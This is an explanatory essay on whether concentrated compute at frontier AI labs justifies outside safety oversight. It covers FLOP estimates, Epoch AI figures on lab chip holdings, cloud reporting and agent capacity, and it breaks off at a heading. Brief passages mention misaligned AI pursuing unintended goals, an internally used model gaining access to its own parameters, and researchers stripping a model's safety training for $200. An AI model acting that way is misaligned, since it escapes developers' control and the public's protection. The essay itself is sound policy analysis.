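# Whether concentrated computing power at frontier AI labs is a basis for safety oversight

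## What is compute, and how does the argument from compute to oversight run?

Building a large AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which specialised chips carry out in data centres. People in the field call this computing power "compute". A few developers have far more of it than anyone else. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, counts five labs at the frontier of AI compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Anthropic and SpaceXAI.

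Governments take an interest in compute partly because they fear what the largest models could do. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists biological weapons, large-scale influence operations and harm from misaligned AI (systems that pursue unintended goals) among the extreme risks. Lawmakers who want to guard against these risks have to decide which companies and models to watch, and several have chosen compute as the test. The European Union's AI Act uses it, and so did a 2023 US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

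Oversight here means a duty imposed from outside the lab to report to a government, submit to tests or audits, or get permission. It doesn't include the checks a lab runs on itself. Whether concentrated compute justifies oversight depends partly on facts about machines and partly on how companies behave. This section covers the machines first because much of the confusion in this debate is about units.

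### Operations and speed

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these steps, and it is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al.) compares the total to the distance a car has travelled and the chip's rate to the car's speed. Nvidia's A100 chip, for example, has a peak rate of 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that rate, one chip would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

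A lab's chip capacity is the combined speed of all the chips it can use. Labs use several kinds of chip, so analysts convert everything into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total capacity. Nvidia lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes the chip skips over zeros. Without this shortcut, the peak is about 990 trillion, the number Sastry and colleagues use.

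Real training runs fall well short of the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports about 400 trillion (4 × 10^14) useful operations per second from each chip at that scale, or 41% of the peak. That rate per chip is realistic for H100s in a large, well-run cluster.

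### Training, inference and research

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. The model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training means showing the model trillions of tokens and adjusting the parameters to improve its predictions. Inference means running the finished model.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the two estimates that most people still use. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change. That pass costs about twice as much, 4N, and the sum is 6N for every training token. Hence:

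- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- compute to generate one token ≈ 2 × active parameters

The word "active" matters because many recent models send each token through only part of the network. The estimates of compute per token and for training therefore count only the parameters used to process each token.

The estimates are accurate for a rule of thumb. When Meta planned Llama 3 with a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, its researchers' scaling formula gave a model size of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens of training data. Multiplying the two numbers together and then by 6 gives 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about 5% over the budget. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a paper that estimates the carbon emissions of training, gives a range of 5 to 8 for the multiplier and uses 6.

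The simple rule underestimates the computation for long documents because it leaves out the work of relating each token to the text before it, which grows with the length of the text. In Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula, with Llama 3's dimensions, this work adds about 4% to the simple rule's estimate when the model works with 8,192 tokens at a time and about two-thirds when it works with 131,072.

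Training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference, but a popular model generates so many tokens that the two totals can be similar. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* starts from an early figure by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of about 100 billion tokens generated a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training on 10 trillion tokens takes nearly the same amount of compute as generating those 36 trillion. Epoch's analysis suggests this is no coincidence, because a lab that can trade training compute against inference compute while keeping performance steady should use comparable amounts of each.

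Research compute is all the computing a developer uses to build better AI, including failed experiments and, more recently, the AI agents that help with the research. It is much larger than the training run that produces any one model. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a small share of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The gap is probably smaller when measured in FLOP rather than dollars, because experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do. A rule that counts only the compute used to train a finished model therefore misses most of a developer's research.

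Pistillo and colleagues point out that no standard exists for measuring the compute used to develop even a single model. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage on general text, while the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count pre-training alone. The total also depends on what counts as an operation. According to figures in *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling AI infrastructure, Google's PaLM model ran at 46.2% of its chips' peak if one counts only the arithmetic that the model strictly required, and at 57.8% if one counts everything the hardware did, which makes the second total a quarter higher.

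### A worked example

Take 100,000 H100s, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Together they do 4 × 10^19 per second. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which the revoked US order applied, then takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

A run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, takes about 3 days on the same cluster. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a model with one trillion active parameters on about 17 trillion tokens.

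A developer with 1,000 of these chips would need almost eight years for the larger run. Nobody would start a run that long, because better chips and methods would overtake it. Cluster size therefore limits how large a model a developer can practically train from scratch, which is the simplest way compute separates the large labs from everyone else.

### Memory and parallelism

A cluster needs memory as well as speed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a parameter stored at 16 bits takes two bytes. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore fills 140 gigabytes and needs at least two H100s just to run. The version of Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters needs eleven. Training takes far more memory, because the chips must also store intermediate results and a running record of how each parameter is changing.

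Developers therefore split the work across many chips, which engineers call parallelism. Meta combined four methods for Llama 3. Tensor parallelism splits individual blocks of parameters across chips. Pipeline parallelism gives different layers of the model to different chips. Context parallelism divides a long text, and data parallelism has groups of chips work on separate batches of text and synchronise after every step.

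All of this requires the chips to exchange results constantly. Nvidia's links between neighbouring H100s carry 900 gigabytes per second, while the network that joined the servers in Meta's cluster carried 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) per second. A developer therefore cannot easily replace one large cluster with the same number of chips scattered around the world.

Inference speed depends heavily on memory speed. When the 70-billion-parameter model runs on two H100s for a single user, each chip has to read its half of the parameters, 70 gigabytes, for every new token. At 3.35 terabytes per second this takes about 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic would take about 0.07 milliseconds at peak speed. Serving many users at once lets them share each read, but FLOP per second is still a poor guide to how much inference a chip can do. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that compares chips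 for inference by memory and inter-chip communication as well as FLOP per second.

### The argument in five steps

The argument from compute to oversight runs as follows:

1. A few labs hold far more compute than anyone else.
2. That compute gives them dangerous capabilities that others lack.
3. These capabilities appear at those labs first, and at a pace that makes early oversight useful.
4. The public cannot rely on the labs' own safety practices alone.
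5. Compute is a workable way to pick whom to oversee.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that frontier training runs are so expensive that regulators can concentrate on five to ten very large companies. Belfield adds that governments often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release, when someone may already have stolen it or done harm with it. They therefore use compute as a stand-in for capabilities they cannot yet observe.

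None of the five steps is obviously wrong, but each could fail, and the consequences differ.

If compute were spread evenly across hundreds of firms, overseers would have no short list of companies to watch. They would have to regulate AI products at the point of use or chips at the factory. Belfield concedes that the whole approach would be much less compelling if better algorithms or distributed training put frontier work within reach of many more groups. "Hold" in this step means "can use", because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their capacity from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*.

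The claim about dangerous capabilities could be wrong in two ways. If more compute did not produce dangerous capabilities, its concentration would be a matter for competition authorities rather than safety overseers. If small amounts of compute could produce them too, overseeing the large labs would still make sense, but it would miss some dangerous models. There is some evidence that small amounts can be enough. Sastry and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, which reached superhuman performance at predicting protein structures with fewer than 10^23 operations, and they warn that a specialised biological model of similar size could be dangerous. They also cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. They respond that any fixed level of capability gets cheaper every year while the highest level keeps getting more expensive, so the newest dangers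 should still appear first where compute is concentrated. This is plausible for general-purpose models but does not address narrow ones, which Sastry and colleagues say need other policies.

Timing can weaken the argument. If competitors match a dangerous capability within weeks, an overseer inside the leading lab learns of the danger but can do little to stop it from spreading. If dangers instead emerge slowly and visibly, ordinary product rules and lawsuits could deal with them after the fact, making early oversight unnecessary. The case for acting early is strongest for harms that could happen before release. Sastry and colleagues argue that a model used only inside the company might gain access to private code or its own parameters, and that rules about public deployment would not cover it. They add that some harms would be too large for any company to pay for afterwards.

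The step about safety practices is easy to skip, but the amount of compute a lab has does not support it. A company could own a million chips and still test its models very well. If labs did this reliably, outside oversight would add cost and perhaps some public reassurance, but not much safety. Defenders of oversight do not have to show bad faith, only that a lab keeps the profit from moving quickly while other people bear part of the harm if something goes wrong. Finding out whether labs in fact cut corners requires examining their record as well as their chip counts.

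If compute turns out to be a bad way to decide what to regulate, the case for oversight survives, but the law needs a different trigger, such as revenue, research spending, number of users or the results of capability tests. Heim and Koessler think most of these are worse as a first filter, because a regulator can estimate training compute before training begins, but can't test capabilities without a model or count users before a product is released. If the earlier steps of the argument fail, there is much less reason to have a rule at all.

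Doubts about the separate steps also compound. If each of the first four has an 80% chance of being right, and they are independent, the chance that all four are right is only about 41%. That may be enough to justify a light duty, such as notifying a regulator of a large training run, because the possible harm is severe. It is a much weaker basis for a licence or a ban. Heim and Koessler similarly say that crude measures of risk should trigger only less costly and less definitive requirements.

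### Reason, marker and lever

People who say that compute "matters for safety" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

Compute can be a reason for concern on the grounds that a lab is dangerous because of what its chips allow it to build and run. This causal claim depends on the argument's steps about concentration, capability and timing.

Compute can also be a marker for finding the companies and models that deserve a closer look. A marker is useful if it accompanies the danger often enough and is easy to check, even if it doesn't cause the danger. Heim and Koessler defend compute in this role, as an "initial filter". They say training compute correlates with a model's loss (its prediction error), loss with capability, and capability with risk, and they accept that every link is imperfect. So they would use compute to decide who must report and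 run evaluations, and base most decisions about safeguards on the results of those evaluations. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly places special duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, although reaching that number doesn't itself make a platform dangerous.

A common objection to markers is that companies will game them. Compute is fairly hard to game. A developer can tune a model to score lower on a particular test without making it less dangerous, but cutting training compute generally makes the model less capable, unless the developer finds a more efficient training method.

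Finally, compute can be a lever, because a government can limit what people build by controlling their access to chips. US export controls on chips for China work this way. Belfield proposes letting companies amass frontier quantities of chips only if they submit to oversight. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that cannot be linked into large clusters or that stop working when a licence lapses, but they call technical enforcement of this kind "highly speculative". Controlling access works only if the government can withhold the chips and the target cannot find a substitute.

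In practice, people can accept or act on one of the three claims without the others. A law can use training compute to identify which developers must publish a safety plan without restricting anyone's access to chips. Export controls restrict whole countries' access to chips without distinguishing safe models from risky ones. A person could also believe that compute makes labs dangerous but that a FLOP count is a hopeless legal test, perhaps because experiments and inference matter more than the final training run.

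### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues give the best-known account of why compute would make a good marker and lever. They name four properties: compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and it has a concentrated supply chain. They rate the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same scale:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
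|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute is detectable because large clusters are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs an industrial building with permits and a power connection. Finding the building does not reveal what runs inside, because most large data centres host ordinary computing and tenants use much of the hardware remotely. An overseer would therefore need reports from the cloud companies as well as satellite images.

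Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever has the chips can keep others from using them, if necessary by cutting the power. Two users also cannot use the same capacity at the same time. Algorithms are very different, because a published method is easy to copy. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed and memory, whereas nobody has a good measure of how talented a research team is. The compute used to train a particular model is harder to measure than hardware, because the figure depends on the conventions described above and usually on the developer's own records.

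One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues also put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design above 90%, but the market has since changed. According to Epoch AI, shipments of TPUs, the chips Google designs with Broadcom, had reached 2 million H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2026.

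Chip supply can be concentrated even if AI labs are not. If TSMC divided its output equally among a thousand developers, governments would still have a chokepoint at the factory, but a few labs would not hold most of the compute. The four properties make compute convenient to govern, but that is not in itself a reason to govern it. Sastry and colleagues argue separately that compute is important because of its role in frontier models.

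They also expect a given level of capability to become somewhat harder to govern through compute each year, because chips get cheaper, algorithms need fewer operations, and better methods for training across several sites could make large single clusters less necessary. A fairly small group of people makes this case. Heim is an author of three of the works discussed here and Belfield of two, so agreement among these works should not count as several independent judgments.

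### The separate worry about private power

Some people object to concentrated compute because of who gets to build advanced AI and who gets to decide, more than because of accidents or weapons. Andy Konwinski raises this objection in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, while accepting that advanced AI could be dangerous. Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade a product's answers when users seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski objected less to the decision itself than to the company's assumption that it had the right to decide.

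The worry about private power is separate from the worry about unsafe models. If the largest models were perfectly safe, a handful of companies would still control a basic resource of the economy, and Konwinski's complaint would still apply. Much of the complaint about private power would go away if an accountable public body owned all the chips, but a badly tested model could still do just as much damage.

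The remedies can conflict. Konwinski wants a publicly supported research commons with frontier-scale compute, which would give more people access to powerful systems, while many safety proposals would restrict those systems to a few organizations and monitor them closely. Sastry and colleagues concede that control over compute could entrench inequality and encourage powerful companies to capture the regulator, so a poorly designed safety rule could concentrate power further.

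Konwinski's argument does share some ground with the case for safety oversight, since it holds that wide participation is itself a safety measure because independent researchers find mistakes that insiders miss. Konwinski's line that "good intentions are not a governance system" would equally support outside inspection of the labs. But someone persuaded only by the worry about power has reason to support competition policy or public investment in compute. They would need further evidence about danger and about the labs' conduct before supporting safety inspections.

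## How much of the world's AI compute do frontier labs use?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so checking whether a few labs have far more compute than anyone else requires counting chips both by owner and by user. Epoch AI publishes estimates of both.

### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, five American companies known as hyperscalers, own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI puts their combined share at about two-thirds in one summary and at 71% in a more exact breakdown for the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owns about a quarter of the world total, roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

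All five except Meta rent chips to other companies through their cloud businesses. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company. Anthropic gets most of its compute from Amazon and Google, and added CoreWeave and SpaceX in 2026. Google and Meta own many chips that their AI labs can't use. About half of Google's AI capacity goes to its cloud business, and Meta needs a large part of its capacity to choose which posts and ads people see on Facebook and Instagram.

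Chinese companies own just over 5% of the total, or roughly a million H100-equivalents. This estimate excludes chips they rent abroad and smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 Nvidia chips to China in 2024. Even several times that number would not bring Chinese companies close to the American hyperscalers, which own millions.

### How much the labs use

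In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute was 10 to 15% at the end of 2025. It judged that the five best-resourced labs together probably used less than half.

The percentages depend heavily on the world total, which is uncertain. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but new chips can sit uninstalled for months. About 16 million were running if the usual delay is one quarter, but only about 12 million if it is two.

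In September 2026, Epoch AI followed this with a separate estimate for each lab. The table gives the medians in H100-equivalents and, for 2025, the range that Epoch thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true figure. The medians for 2024 come mostly from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
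| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that nobody outside the companies can be sure which had more.

The five medians for 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the compute in use if 16 million were running. If a longer wait for installation meant that only 12 million were running, the share would be about 47%. This is lower than 6.1 million divided by 12 million (51%) because the longer wait would also leave Google and Meta with fewer working chips to give their labs. A slim majority is possible, but only if the wait was long and the individual estimates were too low overall.

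Epoch AI says the rest of the world's AI compute likely goes to recommendation systems, open-weight language models, image and video generators, robotics, biology models and the work of smaller AI developers, but it doesn't attempt a full breakdown.

### The gap to other developers

The five labs don't need a majority of all compute to be far ahead of other developers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone used more compute than all Chinese companies together owned. Company accounts show a similar gap in spending. According to figures collected by Epoch AI, the Chinese developer Z.ai spent about $190 million on compute in the first half of 2025, and MiniMax spent about $180 million in the first nine months. Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion over the full year, about 18 times Z.ai's annual rate and 28 times MiniMax's.

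China's six leading AI firms will struggle to close the compute gap using only their own earnings. They earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

Microsoft and Amazon are harder to classify because both develop large models, but Epoch says it doesn't know how much compute they use for this. Their labs seem less advanced than Google's or Meta's, but each parent company owns enough chips to change that. A regulator deciding which companies to watch would therefore want to include owners that could redirect their chips to developing models, as well as the five labs.

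A list of labs based on last year's compute could be badly out of date, because access to chips can change quickly. In May 2026, SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. The data centre has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, nearly a quarter of the compute Anthropic was using five months earlier.

### How Epoch makes the estimates

The ownership figures start from chip makers' accounts. Nvidia reports its revenue from data-centre chips, and Epoch AI uses prices and Nvidia's comments about its products to estimate how many of each chip were sold. It then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* expresses the most confidence in the Nvidia figures and the least in those for Amazon's Trainium chips. In most of its ranges for chip sales, the upper end is about twice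 the lower end.

Epoch can estimate OpenAI's compute from electricity because OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed its total capacity over time. It reported 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025. An H100, with its share of the server and other equipment, draws about 1,450 watts, so 1.9 gigawatts could run 1.3 million of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but has 2.53 times the peak speed, so the same power could run GB200s equivalent to 2.3 million H100s. Epoch assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, which gives the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s.

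Epoch AI checked its power-based estimate against OpenAI's spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents at typical rental prices. That is reassuringly close to the power-based estimate, although the two methods disagree more for 2024, when spending implies 506,000 and power implies 384,000.

The Anthropic estimate rests on weaker evidence. It relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. As a competitor, OpenAI has an interest in making that number look small. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill suggests an even lower figure. The bill was 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. The gap may exist because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less per chip. There is also some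 physical evidence, since the data-centre campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

DeepMind's figure comes from multiplying three numbers. Epoch estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, that 69% of them were running, and that DeepMind used 46% of those. The 46% involves what Epoch calls "significant guesswork" and could plausibly be anything from a third to two-thirds. Meta's figure is also uncertain, since Epoch puts the lab's share of Meta's working chips between 33% and 80% and calls this range "vibe-sy".

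SpaceXAI's compute is the easiest to estimate, because SpaceX has published chip counts for its data centres and Epoch can follow their construction on satellite images. Even so, the documentation gives 635,000 for the end of 2025, slightly above the figure in the September announcement.

Epoch's estimates for every lab share some weaknesses. They use H100-equivalents, which compare chips by their peak speed on paper, and they count rented chips even when idle. Epoch also treats Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest independent labs, differently. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch includes that computing in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for it. Epoch excludes the computing Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its customers, which might raise OpenAI's figure by as much as 25%.

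The ownership and usage estimates also rely on much of the same chip-sales data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. These problems probably don't change the broad picture. An error of 30% in one lab's total could change the ranking of the five, but it wouldn't bring Z.ai or MiniMax close to them.

### Growth

OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. The five labs' combined compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled. Their share of the compute from all chips sold rose from about 22% to 31%. The 22% figure, for 2024, is rough because Epoch had even less information then about how Google and Meta divided their chips.

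The labs' share has probably kept rising in 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. Because chips get cheaper for a given speed, the labs' compute should be growing faster than their spending.

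In what Epoch AI calls a naive illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their use every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. The main reason to doubt this is the money it would require. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and once the labs use most of the supply, they can keep quadrupling their use only if that spending more than doubles annually. Either the labs' growth slows or they come to use most of the world's AI compute, and Epoch thinks both could happen.

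### Research, training and customers

OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between serving customers and research, including training. Research had taken a larger share in 2024. The research compute in 2025 cost about $8 billion and amounted to about 900,000 H100-equivalents at the end of the year, nearly as many as all Chinese companies owned for all purposes.

Anthropic devoted a larger share of its compute spending to research, about 60% in 2025. It spent $4.1 billion on training and related work and about $2.7 billion on serving customers. Epoch AI calculated the second figure from press reports that Anthropic had $4.5 billion in revenue and a gross margin of 40%, so the estimate depends on the accuracy of those reports. Research took 79% of compute spending at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai, because developers with few customers spend little on serving them.

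The evidence for DeepMind is indirect. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported spending $16.8 billion in 2025 in a category that is mostly shared AI research. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind used around a million H100-equivalents for research. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40% of Google's total capacity. That is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that half went to its cloud business, because only 10% would remain for the consumer chatbot, search and advertising.

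These are estimates of annual budgets, and a lab can move chips between research and serving customers at any time. Anyone proposing a cap on research compute would need much better figures than the public has.

### Cloud providers as a second point of oversight

OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, so their cloud providers already have billing records of how many chips they use and for how long. A regulator could require providers to report very large customers, then compare those reports with what the labs say about themselves. The reports could also reveal a developer that nobody had thought to watch, or a Chinese company renting chips abroad, whose use isn't counted in the ownership figures.

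*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, in which Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its operations and need for compute, and may use this to compete with it. This suggests the providers can see quite a lot. But a regulator shouldn't rely on them to police the labs. All three compete with Anthropic, have invested in it and buy its products, so they could have reasons to treat it too harshly or too gently. Such motives could distort a judgment about whether a customer is safe more easily than a report of how many chips it rents.

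Reports from cloud providers would cover only part of the frontier labs' compute. OpenAI and Anthropic account for a little under half of the five labs' combined compute. DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI mostly use chips that their parent companies own, so there is usually no outside supplier whose figures could be compared with theirs. A regulator would have to get their figures from the parent companies or inspect the data centres.

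Even when a lab rents its computing power, one provider sees only part of the work. Forlini reports that Anthropic has built software that distributes its computing across several clouds and chips from four makers. A regulator would need to add up the reports from every provider to know a lab's total usage. The regulator would also need the lab's own records, because the providers' bills wouldn't show whether the chips were training a new model or serving customers.

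The list of suppliers is also changing. Around the end of September 2026, Anthropic began signing leases for its own data-centre programme, Anthropic Direct, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. Outside partners will secure the land and power and manage the sites, so they too will know how large the sites are. But a reporting rule written only for the big cloud companies could miss these partners.

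## What can a lab do with more compute, memory and parallel machines?

A lab with a large stock of chips can train bigger models, run more experiments at once, let a model reason for longer about each problem, and run many copies of a model together. Training and experiments lead to better models, while longer reasoning and extra copies get more work out of an existing model. Outsiders can rent some of these capabilities but not others, which affects how much an overseer gains by watching the labs.

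### Training runs and experiments

A lab with more compute doesn't always train a bigger model. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Epoch thinks OpenAI had not yet worked out how to use more compute well in post-training, the stage after training on general text, and didn't want to delay the release. Including experiments, developing GPT-5 probably still took more compute than developing GPT-4.5.

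Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Experiments need so much compute partly because a method that improves a small model may not improve a large one, so researchers have to test it at scale. If a lab planning a run of 10^26 FLOP wants to test an idea at 1% of that size, the test takes about seven hours on 100,000 H100s working at the rate Meta achieved for Llama 3, and 29 days on 1,000. The lab with more chips can therefore test a hundred ideas in the time the smaller developer needs to test one, and can discard most of them.

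Smaller developers have some ways to work around having less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose researchers developed new methods while short of chips, and suggests that large labs may avoid risky ideas because a failed run costs them more. A follower can also copy successful methods without repeating the failed experiments. Some experiments also need little compute. Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, describes a program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an AI agent edits training code, tests each change in a five-minute experiment on a single chip, and keeps the changes that help. It can run about 100 experiments in eight hours overnight. Testing whether those changes still help at frontier scale requires a large cluster.

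### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and each extra step uses more tokens. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls this sequential scaling, and uses parallel scaling to mean having a model make many separate attempts. The paper's mathematical model reproduces a pattern already seen in experiments, in which accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points. If that number were 10, a lab with twice a rival's compute would score only 3 points higher, while a lab with a thousand times as much could reach 90% where the rival reached 60%.

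In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's team for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad attributes its breakthrough to letting the model think for hours instead of seconds.

Long reasoning also takes time, which a lab can only partly reduce by spending more. At 50 tokens per second, a chain of reasoning a million tokens long takes about five and a half hours, and the model has to write the tokens in order. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates how much an operator can speed this up by changing how it divides the model among chips and how many users it serves at once. A lab in a hurry can pay more per token for faster text, but network delays eventually limit the speed.

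### How many agents fit on 100,000 chips?

An agent is a model running in a loop, using tools such as a code editor and acting on the results. A rough calculation gives the number of agents a large cluster could run. Assume 100,000 H100s that each do 10^14 useful operations per second, a quarter of Meta's rate in training, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for memory. Assume also a model with 2 × 10^12 parameters, of which 2 × 10^11 are active for each token. Then:

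- the cluster does 100,000 × 10^14 = 10^19 operations per second
- each token takes 2 × (2 × 10^11) = 4 × 10^11 operations
- the cluster generates 10^19 ÷ (4 × 10^11) = 25 million tokens per second
- at 50 tokens per second each, that is enough for 500,000 agents

Memory limits reduce this number. All 2 × 10^12 parameters must be in memory, even though only a tenth are active at a time. At one byte each, they take up 2,000 gigabytes, which fills 25 chips of 80 gigabytes. The cluster could hold 4,000 copies of the model, or replicas, but that would leave no memory for running them.

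Many agents can share a replica, because the parameters are the same for all of them. What each agent needs for itself is working memory, called the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all the text the agent has in view. Without it, the chips would have to reprocess that text for every new token. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) gives a formula for its size, which for one agent comes to:

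working memory = 2 × tokens in view × bytes per number × layers × width of the model

Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. With those dimensions and one byte per number, an agent with 100,000 tokens in view would need 413 gigabytes, more than five chips to itself. Developers have found ways to shrink this. Llama 3 stores one set of results for every 16 of its attention heads (the parts that relate each token to earlier text), and this cuts the requirement to about 26 gigabytes. The number of agents then depends on how many chips the operator gives each replica:

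| Chips per replica | Replicas | Agents that fit in each | Agents in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 77 | 154,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 232 | 232,000 |

Larger replicas use less memory on duplicate parameters, but their chips have to exchange results across a wider network. Even if the parameters took up no memory, the cluster would have room for only about 310,000 of these agents. If each agent kept 20,000 tokens in context instead of 100,000, memory would no longer be the constraint, and the 50-chip arrangement could support the full 500,000.

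Full memory also slows the agents down. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* assumes that each step takes as long as the arithmetic or the memory reads, whichever is slower. In a 50-chip replica with 77 agents, the arithmetic to generate one token for every agent takes about 6 milliseconds. Reading an H100's entire memory takes 24, so each agent generates about 42 tokens per second instead of 50. Operators can increase this speed with speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, permits such techniques in its benchmark for agent workloads because operators use them in practice.

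OpenAI had about 17 times as much compute as this imaginary cluster at the end of 2025. If its chips had the same balance of memory and speed as H100s, the 50-chip arrangement would give it about 2.6 million agents. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) gives a higher estimate of tens of millions, but it counts the human workers the AI could match, and only on a narrow set of tasks. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped worldwide through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions with efficient open models. Anyone quoting a number of agents should therefore also give the size of the model and how much text each agent has in view.

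### Work that has to happen in order

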